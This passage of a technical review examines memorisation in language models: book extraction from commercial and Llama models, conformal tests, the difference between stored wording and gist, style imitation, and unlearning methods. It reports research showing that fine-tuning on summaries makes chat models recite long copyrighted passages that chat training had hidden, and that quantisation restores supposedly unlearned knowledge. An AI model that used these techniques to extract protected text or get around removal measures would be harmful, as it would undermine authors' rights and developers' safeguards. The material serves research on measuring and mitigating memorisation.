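Claude also produced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the four systems produced any of *The Duchess War*, a historical romance with almost no coverage in the Llama models, or of a novel published in July 2025, which served as a control. The contrast between books therefore appears in commercial models too. But Ahmed and colleagues chose most of the titles because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, so the results can't show how many books these systems have memorised.

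Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of it near-verbatim, though its output retold the opening scene in different words, with the same characters and events.

### Whether output proves memory

Morris and colleagues object that a language model can also produce the right string through general skill. They add that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost anything, and that limiting the prompt's length or using only the text before the passage doesn't fully solve this problem.

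The objection is strong for short or predictable strings but much weaker for books. At the usual rate of 50 tokens to 38 words, Gemini's longest passage is about 12,000 tokens. If general knowledge of English leaves 3 bits of uncertainty per token, the passage contains about 36,000 bits that such knowledge doesn't predict. A short opening can't supply that much information, and a model can't guess it through general skill.

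In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues accept that output alone proves nothing, but argue that a matched comparison provides the missing evidence. They also point out that text critics regard as new to a model may have near-copies in its training data. Misleading results from one extraction method don't discredit another that has been checked against unseen text.

The two groups take similar approaches, since both subtract a baseline for predictability. Morris and colleagues compare two models on the same text, so their result is too low if the reference model has also memorised the text. Cooper and colleagues use a single model to compare two texts, which makes their result depend on how similar the texts are.

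### The conformal test

To turn the comparison into a rule with a known error rate, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, which ranks a passage among controls that the model can't have memorised. It has four steps:

1. Draw N control passages from text that the model never trained on. They should match the passage under test in source, format and length.
2. Score the controls and the passage in the same way, for instance by the probability of the exact continuation.
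3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (N + 1).
4. Conclude that the model has memorised the passage only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

With 999 controls and a chosen rate of 1%, the passage must score higher than the tenth-highest control. If the model had never trained on the passage either, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would pass at most 1% of the time. The lowest rate that N controls can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.02% for 5,000 controls.

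The guarantee holds regardless of why unseen text scores highly. Predictable wording, or a prompt that gives away the answer, also raises the controls' scores, so the passage needs a higher score to pass the test. But the controls must be as easy to predict as the passage would be if the model hadn't memorised it. If they are harder, the test will report memorisation where there is none. The error rate also applies to each passage separately, so a test of thousands of passages will produce some false positives.

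Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024. False positives could account for about 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions, and the test can't identify which ones. For 50-token continuations, the controls produced one match, which was text the model had probably trained on.

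Short continuations have higher raw extraction rates, but long ones give stronger evidence of memorisation. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting the baseline, 2.64% of training passages showed memorisation with 50-token continuations, compared with 1.06% with 10-token continuations.

### Thresholds for single books

The conformal test needs a random sample of comparable passages, which isn't available for a question about one book. Cooper and colleagues instead used a newer book by the same author to set the threshold, as the first section described for *The Da Vinci Code*. They tested four such pairs of books on Llama 3.1 70B.

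Quotations first had to be removed from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could have memorised from elsewhere. With the quotations removed, the probability thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A model can therefore lack 70 to 90 bits of the information needed to reproduce a 50-token passage and still give that passage a higher probability than any in the unseen book.

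For three of the pairs, the results differ greatly from the coverage that the 200-book study found with its cut-off of 0.1%:

| Book | Coverage at 0.1% | Coverage above the matched threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.3% | 31.3% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above its threshold, so the lower bar doesn't make every book look memorised.

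The order of the three books reverses between the columns. *The Da Vinci Code* has the least text extractable at 0.1% but the most above its threshold, even though its threshold was the strictest. Extraction at 0.1% is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of a book the weights hold. The results also mean that partial storage, which an optimal encoder should avoid except at the repetition threshold, is common in at least three books.

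Passages just above a threshold are weak evidence, because the threshold is the highest score in one control book and another control book could score higher. The threshold therefore has no guaranteed error rate. But when Cooper and colleagues made the thresholds 100,000 times stricter, the three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

Courts may care more about the first column than the second. Lemley and Cooper describe two contrasting rulings from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics it had reproduced, while an English court decided that the image model Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a model only when a user can easily extract the work. Under that test, most of the memorised text of *The Da Vinci Code* might not count as a copy.

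### What only the training data could settle

Extracting a long passage from a model shows that the model trained on that passage or a close copy, but not where the passage came from. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced several quotations that appear in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Without the training data, nobody can tell how much of a memorised novel came from copies of the book and how much from quotations elsewhere.

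Failure to extract a book is even less informative. The model may not have trained on the book, may have trained on it and kept nothing, or may hold it in a form that the prompts didn't elicit. With only short prompts, *Beloved* would have looked mostly absent.

Matched controls also require some knowledge of the training data. The best evidence that a text is new to a model is that it was published after training ended, but not every author has published new work since then. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, died in 1930, so a test of his Sherlock Holmes stories has to use other writers' prose as a control, which is a looser match.

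Most importantly, the book studies can't measure a repetition threshold, because that requires knowing how many copies of each book were in the training data. Among the models in the 200-book study, researchers can count those copies only for Pythia 12B, whose developers published all its training text, including Books3. But Pythia's extractable text covers only 0.4% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 1.9% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so counting copies in its data would reveal little about why Llama 3.1 70B memorized almost all of both novels.

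## What survives as style or gist

According to prediction 5, a model keeps only what a passage below the repetition threshold shares with other text. For a novel, that could include plot points retold in reviews or features common to other novels by the same author. This is the book's gist in one sense, but it isn't necessarily an outline of that particular book with the details removed. The storage budget favours shared content, so a fact told in many wordings should outlast any one of those wordings.

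Models can store blurred copies of single items. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports that when an image-generating model memorises one picture, gist-like and exact recall can emerge at different stages of the same process. What the model stores first depends on what it can already reconstruct from its general knowledge of images. A more exact memory can also be harder to reuse in a new setting. Language models store some text partially too, as with *The Da Vinci Code*. But a model that holds some or all of a passage's wording may not be able to use what the passage says.

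### Recitation without answers

In *Part 3.1* (2023), an earlier part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that has memorized a text word for word can also answer questions about the facts in it. They invented 100,000 people with the same six attributes as in their capacity experiments. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies for 540 passes, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half.

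Given the preceding text of a biography, the model predicted the start of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes. Varying the biographies solved the problem:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
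| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Lack of space can't explain the failure. Each sentence came from one of about 50 templates, so the wording of a biography takes about 34 bits to store. The facts take about 48 more. The total for all 100,000 people is about 8 million bits, but a model of this size can hold about 250 million at 2 bits per parameter.

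A more likely cause is that training did not require the model to link each fact to a name. In the standard order, the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The model can predict the employer perfectly by storing that a person with those details works there, but a question supplies only the name. The birth date comes right after the name, and it was the one fact the model could often supply, getting 33% of answers right. When the sentences appear in several orders, the employer sometimes comes first, and then the model can predict it only from the name.

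Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's activations at successive points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% for every fact before the biography had stated any of them.

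These results suggest that a model can store a verbatim copy of a text without being able to use its gist directly. The model's weights held both the name and the employer, but it couldn't get from one to the other without reciting the text. An ideal decoder could look up the employer in an exact copy, and a user could presumably do the same by having the model recite the biography. The number of bits stored about a text therefore doesn't determine which questions the model can answer. Conversely, Gu and colleagues' models learned facts from biographies whose wording changed every time, so they had the facts without any fixed text to recite.

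The failure is probably milder in ordinary training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the training data from the start, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Rewording the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else. Web text contains many questions and descriptions of famous people, so a model may learn to link facts to names even for someone it has read about in only one wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and likewise treats varied wording as essential for knowledge.

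### Meaning and wording in more realistic text

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with text that looks more like the web. They distinguished verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the meaning survives in other words, and from stylistic memorisation, where the form survives with a different meaning. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet about each one, and turn the fact sheets into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

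Models trained on the documents improved at multiple-choice questions about the events in fewer than five passes, well before the strongest models could recite the endings of all the documents. This fits the idea that widely restated facts need less exposure than exact wording. Models trained on the fact sheets memorised them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, even though fact sheets state facts more plainly than blog posts do. The comparison is confounded because there were fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each fact sheet more often.

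A second problem is that scores rose almost as much on questions about events the researchers had left out of training as on questions about events in the training data. The gains on the omitted events can't come from memory of the facts. The models may have learned what sort of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent across the whole collection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they can't separate factual from stylistic memorisation in the improvement.

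The Hubble experiment included a better test for memory of wording alone. Wei and colleagues took pairs of paraphrases, planted one of each pair in the training data and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Both versions mean the same thing, so a model that had kept only the gist should not consistently assign a higher probability to the planted one. The models began to do so after as few as four copies. Traces of wording therefore survive at counts where a model can rarely recite a passage, which contradicts a strict reading of prediction 5.

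A model can also accumulate wording from different versions of a text. In an earlier version of their study, Shilov and colleagues planted ten variants of a passage, each with about a third of its tokens replaced. They measured how often a test for training data ranked a planted passage above an unplanted one, where guessing gives 0.5. The test scored 0.68 with the variants and 0.59 with one exact copy. A seemingly blurred memory of one document may therefore come from wording that several documents share.

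Suppressing exact copies doesn't necessarily suppress their meaning. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia 2.8B, which initially reproduced 53.5% of the test passages exactly. Another 30.7% of its outputs weren't exact copies but were close to the original in meaning, according to an automatic similarity score. A small adjustment to the model's activations reduced exact copying but raised the share of these close matches to 35.6%. Some of that rise is automatic, because an exact copy that changes by one word becomes a close match. The similarity score also doesn't distinguish remembered content from ordinary resemblance, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model stored the passages' ideas separately from their wording.

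### Imitating an author

An author's style consists of habits that recur across many passages, so storing one habit can lower the log loss on thousands of sentences. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) uses log loss to measure style. The researchers trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors and tested every model on text none of them had trained on. The model trained on an author's other work always had the lowest loss on that author's text, which was enough to identify all eight. Stored passages can't explain the result, since the test text was new.

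The same study also tested which features carry an author's style. Models trained only on content words, or only on function words such as "the" and "of", could still distinguish the authors, though less well. Models trained on sequences of parts of speech did poorly, so grammatical structure alone seems less distinctive than word choice.

Readers are a stricter test of imitated style than log loss. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what to write. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's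 complete works, excluding the passages used for the task.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from a model. They judged which excerpt was better written and, with the author's own passage for comparison, which was closer to it in style. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the model's excerpt.

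| Readers | Judged on | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

The study's main results are odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than percentages do. For trained writers judging the style of the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 8.16, which corresponds to choosing its excerpt 74% of the time. The table's figures for prompted models use the same conversion. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a closely related experiment. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning.

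The fine-tuned models apparently didn't need stored passages to imitate an author. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that no output repeated training text verbatim. They also measured its overlap with the author's original passage using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, allowing gaps. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23, where identical texts score 1. Readers' preferences were also unrelated to how much of an author's work the model had trained on, even though the cost of fine-tuning, which depends on the amount of text, varied about twelvefold. More text should have helped if the models relied on stored passages.

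Part of the improvement came from losing the chatbot's usual style. An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés had helped reveal the prompted text as AI-written, but they had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

However, Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that an author's style survives a model's original training, because fine-tuning supplied the author's complete works again. The prompted models had probably trained on many of these authors already, yet the trained writers mostly rejected their imitations. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that prompted models also have trouble imitating everyday writers from five samples of their work. The human writers in Chakrabarty's experiment were at a disadvantage too, since they had 20 samples while the fine-tuned model had the complete works.

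Generated text that overlaps little with one original passage can still contain phrases copied from elsewhere in the author's work. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) therefore compares generated text with the author's whole training corpus and treats high overlap as a warning of memorisation. This matters because fine-tuning a model to write in an author's style can also make it recite the author's text.

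### Wording that fine-tuning brings back

A chat model that retells a novel in new words may still have the exact wording in its weights, not only the gist. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand such summaries in the author's style, with the original excerpts as the target. They then gave the models summaries from 81 books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

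Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output followed the plot but never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the longest copied run was more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced long passages by other writers, whose books could have been in the original training data.

The study's main measure is the share of a book's words that fall within any matching run of five or more words, pooled over all the outputs. This share averaged 48.5% for models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, and the highest figures were around 90%.

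Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the long runs are genuine but argues that these percentages are not a valid measure of memorisation. The accepted minimum length for a run is about 37 words, and a run of five can easily be a coincidence. The summaries in the prompts also supply the model with names, events, their order and sometimes exact phrases. Liu and colleagues exclude any five-word run that appears in the prompt, but a model can still assemble a match from words scattered through the summary. If a summary names two characters and later says that they went down to a marsh, a model might well write a sentence that matches the book without having memorised it.

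Length matters so much because a longer run contains more bits that general knowledge of English doesn't predict. At 3 bits per token, a five-word run contains about 20 such bits. A hundred attempts account for nearly 7 of them, and a detailed summary could easily supply the rest. A run of 460 words contains about 1,800. A summary half as long can hardly supply more than half of these, so at least about 900 must come from the weights.

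Liu and colleagues' own control with synthetic stories supports the objection. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on these stories instead of real books, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled, from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copied run stayed at 18 words.

A revised version of the paper adds several checks, but they only partly resolve the objection. Outputs written for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book on average, well below the main results. But a summary of one book can't leak the names and events of another, so this control doesn't test for the problem Cooper describes. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the longest run that the model reproduced. This is useful evidence about long runs, but not about the short ones that make up most of the coverage. The whole procedure still needs to be run on books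 published after the models' training, as Cooper and colleagues did for Llama with newer books by the same authors.

The revised paper also breaks coverage down by the length of the runs. For models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying 5.6% by the average coverage of 48.5% gives about 2.7% of a typical book. For models fine-tuned and tested on the same author, the equivalent figure is 0.6%. The share is much higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

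Leakage is also unlikely to explain why 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words that GPT-4o produced came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. These passages tended to resemble the summary in content. A description of what happens in a scene can therefore cue stored wording, even when the wording belongs to a similar scene elsewhere.

Chat training mostly hid the wording in Llama 3.1 405B without removing it. This model gives the clearest picture because its developer released versions from before and after chat training. By the five-word measure, the version from before chat training covered up to 92.0% of a book and produced a run of 2,680 words. The chat version covered only 10.5% to 24.5%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The weaknesses that Cooper describes affect the percentages but not the 2,680-word run.

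A paraphrase from a chat model is therefore poor evidence that a book fell below the repetition threshold. Prediction 5 may still hold for many of the other books. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, yet no output copied more than 20 consecutive words from its excerpt. That is the expected result if the model kept only the gist, although a different prompt might still reveal more.

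### The blurry JPEG and the case against "compression"

Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG works best if the picture is the whole web rather than a single page. A model with too little room for every page can merge similar pages and keep what they have in common. That explains how it can retell a plot in new words after losing the sentences of every review it trained on. Lemley and Cooper describe the intuition similarly, as compression that captures broad patterns but keeps little that is specific to any one text.

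Comparing a language model to a JPEG is misleading for single documents, because a JPEG encoder discards fine detail throughout a picture, whereas log loss favours keeping some passages whole. Anyone can blur a sharp picture to get the outline, but the biographies show that a model may store a perfect copy of a biography and still be unable to answer a question about where the person worked.

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects to the word "compression". He is responding to an argument from the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the authors' side likened training to making a ZIP file and described the model as repeating its training data. Sag accepts that the term is technically accurate, but points out that most people associate it with MP3s and JPEGs, which are close substitutes for the originals. Those formats also discard the same kinds of information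 from every file, by rules set in advance. Memorisation in language models is uneven and hard to predict, so proof that a model has memorised one book is little evidence about whether it has memorised another. In Sag's view, the label distracts from the real question of how much of each work the model retains.

Lemley and Cooper reply that technical terms, including legal ones such as "fair use" and "copy", often have misleading everyday meanings. Lawyers explain what those terms mean rather than calling them fallacies, and Lemley and Cooper think "compression" should be treated the same way.

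Sag is right to warn about the everyday meaning, as the courtroom argument he quotes shows. But the technical meaning supports his main conclusion. The weights can hold only a tiny share of the training text, so a memorised novel can't be typical of the whole, and under log loss the theory predicts that models will retain some text better than other text.

Borkar and colleagues accurately predicted which passages of fine-tuning data a model would retain verbatim, using only measurements from the model before fine-tuning. Sag therefore goes too far when he writes that, beyond generalities about copies and timing, nobody can predict which works a model will retain verbatim. He is right in practice about a particular book in a commercial model, because outsiders don't know how many copies were in the training data.

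## Removing memorised text after training

A developer may have to remove a memorised novel or phone number from a finished model, for example after a lawsuit or a request under European data protection law. Retraining without the text would work, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning changes the existing model so that it no longer stores or outputs the chosen text. Stopping the model from outputting a text is much easier than making sure the model no longer stores it.

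### What deletion should cost

Suppose a novel appears 50 times in the training data and 500 reviews retell its plot. The residual bits of a sentence help predict only that sentence, so deleting one raises the total log loss by 50 bits, all on copies of the novel. A bit about how the plot ends also helps predict the reviews, so deleting it adds another 500 bits of loss on text the developer wanted to keep. An ideal editing method could therefore remove the novel's wording without raising the loss on other text, but it could not remove the gist without doing so.

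Hiding a passage requires removing less information from the weights than deleting it does. As the first section showed, a model that lacks 20 of a passage's 150 residual bits will almost never reproduce it, so most extraction tests would count the passage as forgotten. The other 130 bits are still in the weights, and the model will reproduce the passage again if anything restores the missing 20.

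*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) sets a stricter standard. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This means a different answer would have led to the same final weights, apart from random variation. For instance, nobody should be able to tell from the unlearned weights whether the World Health Organization began in 1948, as it did, or in 1949.

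For whole passages, this standard needs an exception for anything that other documents also reveal. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, build that exception in. They imagine a model trained on a *Washington Post* article and a *New York Times* article about the same event, where the developer has the rights only to the first. Their method aims to remove what is unique to the *Times* article and keep the facts that both report. It compares the model's average predictions on the retained text, p, with its average predictions on the retained and unwanted text together, q. It then trains the model to reduce

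½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

This penalty is zero when the unwanted text makes no difference to the model's average predictions. It is similar to residual bits, but applies to the model's predictions rather than its weights. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers detectors based on the model's confidence, so a model might satisfy it with some of the *Times* wording still in its weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) explicitly treats unlearning as a rate-distortion problem, where the aim is to reduce the information about unwanted data while limiting the loss of usefulness.

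### Wording and knowledge

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured wording and knowledge separately. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on the Harry Potter novels and fan-written encyclopedia articles about them, and another on the articles alone. The second model shows what perfect unlearning of the novels would achieve. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the first model, three of which appear below. The scores measure word overlap with the true continuation or the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

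| Model | Wording of the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The model that never trained on the novels scored 86% lower on their wording but only 51% lower on questions about them. In a similar experiment with BBC news articles, the scores were 64% and 48% lower. Wording is therefore more specific to a text than knowledge is, as the compression view predicts. The percentages are rough because unrelated answers can share some words with the correct ones.

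None of the three methods matched the ideal. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse, also destroyed the model's other knowledge. Negative preference optimisation has the same aim but limits how far the model can drift, and the version tested also penalised changes in the model's predictions on the articles. The resulting model still scored 40% below the never-trained model on questions about the articles.

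Who's Harry Potter came closest to removing the wording while keeping the gist, but it deletes nothing from the original model, whose weights stay unchanged. It trains a second copy of the model further on the novels, then lowers the probability of any token that this copy favours more than the original does. On the news articles, the method also halved the score on retained text.

Unlearning can also go too far. If an unlearned model needs 400 bits to encode a passage that would take 150 bits with a model that never saw it, the unlearned model's weights must still contain information that singles out the passage, and an outsider can infer that it was in the training data. Lee and colleagues found that some unlearning methods made the loss on unwanted text abnormally high, while others left it too low.

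### Why one passage is hard to find in the weights

Unlike an ideal editor, a real unlearning method has to find a passage's bits before it can remove them. Huang, Yang and Potts, who planted passages in Pythia, also tested three unlearning methods on text that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo had memorised. For each passage, they tried about 1,000 variants of the prompt, made by moving its start or end or by replacing words with similar ones. The table gives the average length of the longest exact match, in tokens.

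| Method | Original prompt | Start or end moved | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning a few weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing selected neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Removing neurons worked better, but often left the model repeating itself. Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts supplies at most about 10 bits of information, while 12 extra tokens of prose contain about 36 bits, so most of the recovered text must have come from the weights.

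To find out why removal was so hard, the researchers trained pairs of small Pythia models that differed only in whether the training data included the passages. They then copied internal activations from the model that had memorised a passage into its twin. This could make the twin produce the next one or two tokens, but almost never the next four, so no single component held the whole passage. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the twin used its own weights in that layer. Recall therefore relies heavily on general language ability. The same weights can store both general knowledge and a passage's residual bits, even though the two are distinct as information.

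Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that this overlap is worse for natural text. They trained models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then removed the neurons that seemed most responsible for recall. One way of choosing neurons removed the random strings with little damage to the model, but worked poorly on the ordinary stories. Random strings have far more residual bits per token, so the number of bits doesn't determine how easy text is to remove. Ghosal and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network, gradient descent tends to memorise natural text with features the network already uses for general prediction.

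### Isolating memories during training

A developer could try to keep memorised text separate from the start of training. Ghosal and colleagues first let repeated text update only one set of neurons (the memory neurons) and all other text update the rest (the general neurons). The general neurons learned less because they were not trained on the repeated text. Removing the memory neurons also hurt the model, since the general neurons had come to depend on them.

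Their second method, MemSinks, worked better. In the main small-scale experiments, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer are always active, and the rest form a pool. Each text has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the text appears. Other texts rarely switch on exactly the same set, so details of the text can build up in those neurons with little interference. The always-active neurons tend to lose those details between appearances of the text. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

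Ghosal and colleagues tested MemSinks on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text with some repeated children's stories. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and unseen ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated data. For a passage with 150 residual bits, closing half the gap removes about 75 bits, which is enough to prevent verbatim copying, but the shared neurons still hold the rest.

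The method needs every copy of a text to have the same identifier. It still worked when 10% of identifiers were wrong, but much less well at 50%. Near-copies would be a serious problem if each received its own identifier, since they are common even in deduplicated data.

### Editing the finished model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for weights used for memorised text without first choosing which text to remove. They use curvature, which measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage creates high curvature in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text. Directions used for many texts stay curved. Merullo and colleagues remove the flattest components from three layers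 of OLMo 2 7B.

The edit reduced exact recall of a set of memorised web passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Most of this order fits the compression view, since it runs from widely useful rules down to the wording of single passages. Among facts, the model kept the most common kinds almost intact, but its score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Arithmetic is harder to explain because it is widely useful. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises individual sums or needs specialised directions for precise calculation.

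The curvature edit also made ordinary text harder to predict, by about 0.26 bits per token. It generalised better than BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns from examples of unwanted text which weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet left 6% of the web passages intact but 60% of a set of memorised historical quotations, while the curvature edit left 16.1% of the quotations intact.

An even smaller edit can stop recall. Eichin and colleagues ranked Pythia's weights by how much they helped the model learn a sample of 64 memorised sequences, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In the model with 1 billion parameters, zeroing about 2 in every 100,000 weights ended exact recall of the whole sample. The loss on control text rose by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, one component of an attention layer, had the same effect.

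This can be reconciled with the finding that memorised text is spread across the model if many passages depend on the same component for retrieval while most of their wording is stored elsewhere. The ablation may have disabled retrieval without deleting the text. Exact recall also doesn't measure how many bits of information the ablation removed. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on robustness and other predictions are unclear.

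### Training a model to paraphrase

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) leave the memorised text in the model and change what the model tends to write. They found 16,000 web passages that a model could largely reproduce, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Book unlearning" is negative preference optimisation applied to a set of book excerpts.

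| Measure | Original | Book unlearning | ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages largely copied | 33.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| Book passages largely copied | 15.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 11-token sequences in creative writing found in a web corpus | 17.3% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| Famous texts quoted on request | 26.5% | 17.0% | 1.5% |

Unlearning removed the book excerpts it targeted but had little effect elsewhere. ParaPO reduced all three kinds of copying, including copying from books it had not trained on. It also lowered scores on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning by 3 to 5 points, although Qwen 2.5 7B improved slightly on the last two. The worst side effect was that the Llama model could hardly quote famous texts any more. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues used random passages instead of memorised ones, copying from books fell only to 12.6%.

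A second version of ParaPO shows that the method can suppress text without deleting it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues trained Tulu 3, a chat model based on Llama, to copy or paraphrase according to a short instruction. The model largely reproduced 7.6% of the web passages and 10.5% of the famous texts when told not to copy, and 16.1% and 27.5% when told that copying was allowed. The weights were the same both times, so the text was still in them. The researchers also conclude that the model keeps its verbatim memory.

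The version without a switch may suppress text in the same way. Lowering the probability that the model produces a passage from one half to one in a thousand takes only 9 bits of extra loss, so preference training puts little pressure on the model to erase the other 140 or so bits. In creative writing, ParaPO reduced matches of 11 tokens but barely changed matches of five tokens. Chen, Brahman and colleagues suspect that the model starts to copy a passage and then diverges from it.

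### When forgotten text returns

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits (quantisation) so that it needs less memory to run. This can undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to protect a model's usefulness. At full precision, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after rounding to 4 bits they kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

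Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can undo unlearning, because unlearning methods change the weights very little. With N bits, the gap between allowed values is the largest weight in a block divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹. If the largest weight is 0.8, the gap is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.325. At 4 bits both values round to 0.3, so the change is lost, but at 8 bits they round to different values. Rounding is less likely to erase larger changes, but larger changes do more harm to the rest of the model.

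Rounding can't add information about the training data. If Q is the rounding procedure and X the forgotten text, then

I(Q(U(θ)); X) ≤ I(U(θ); X)

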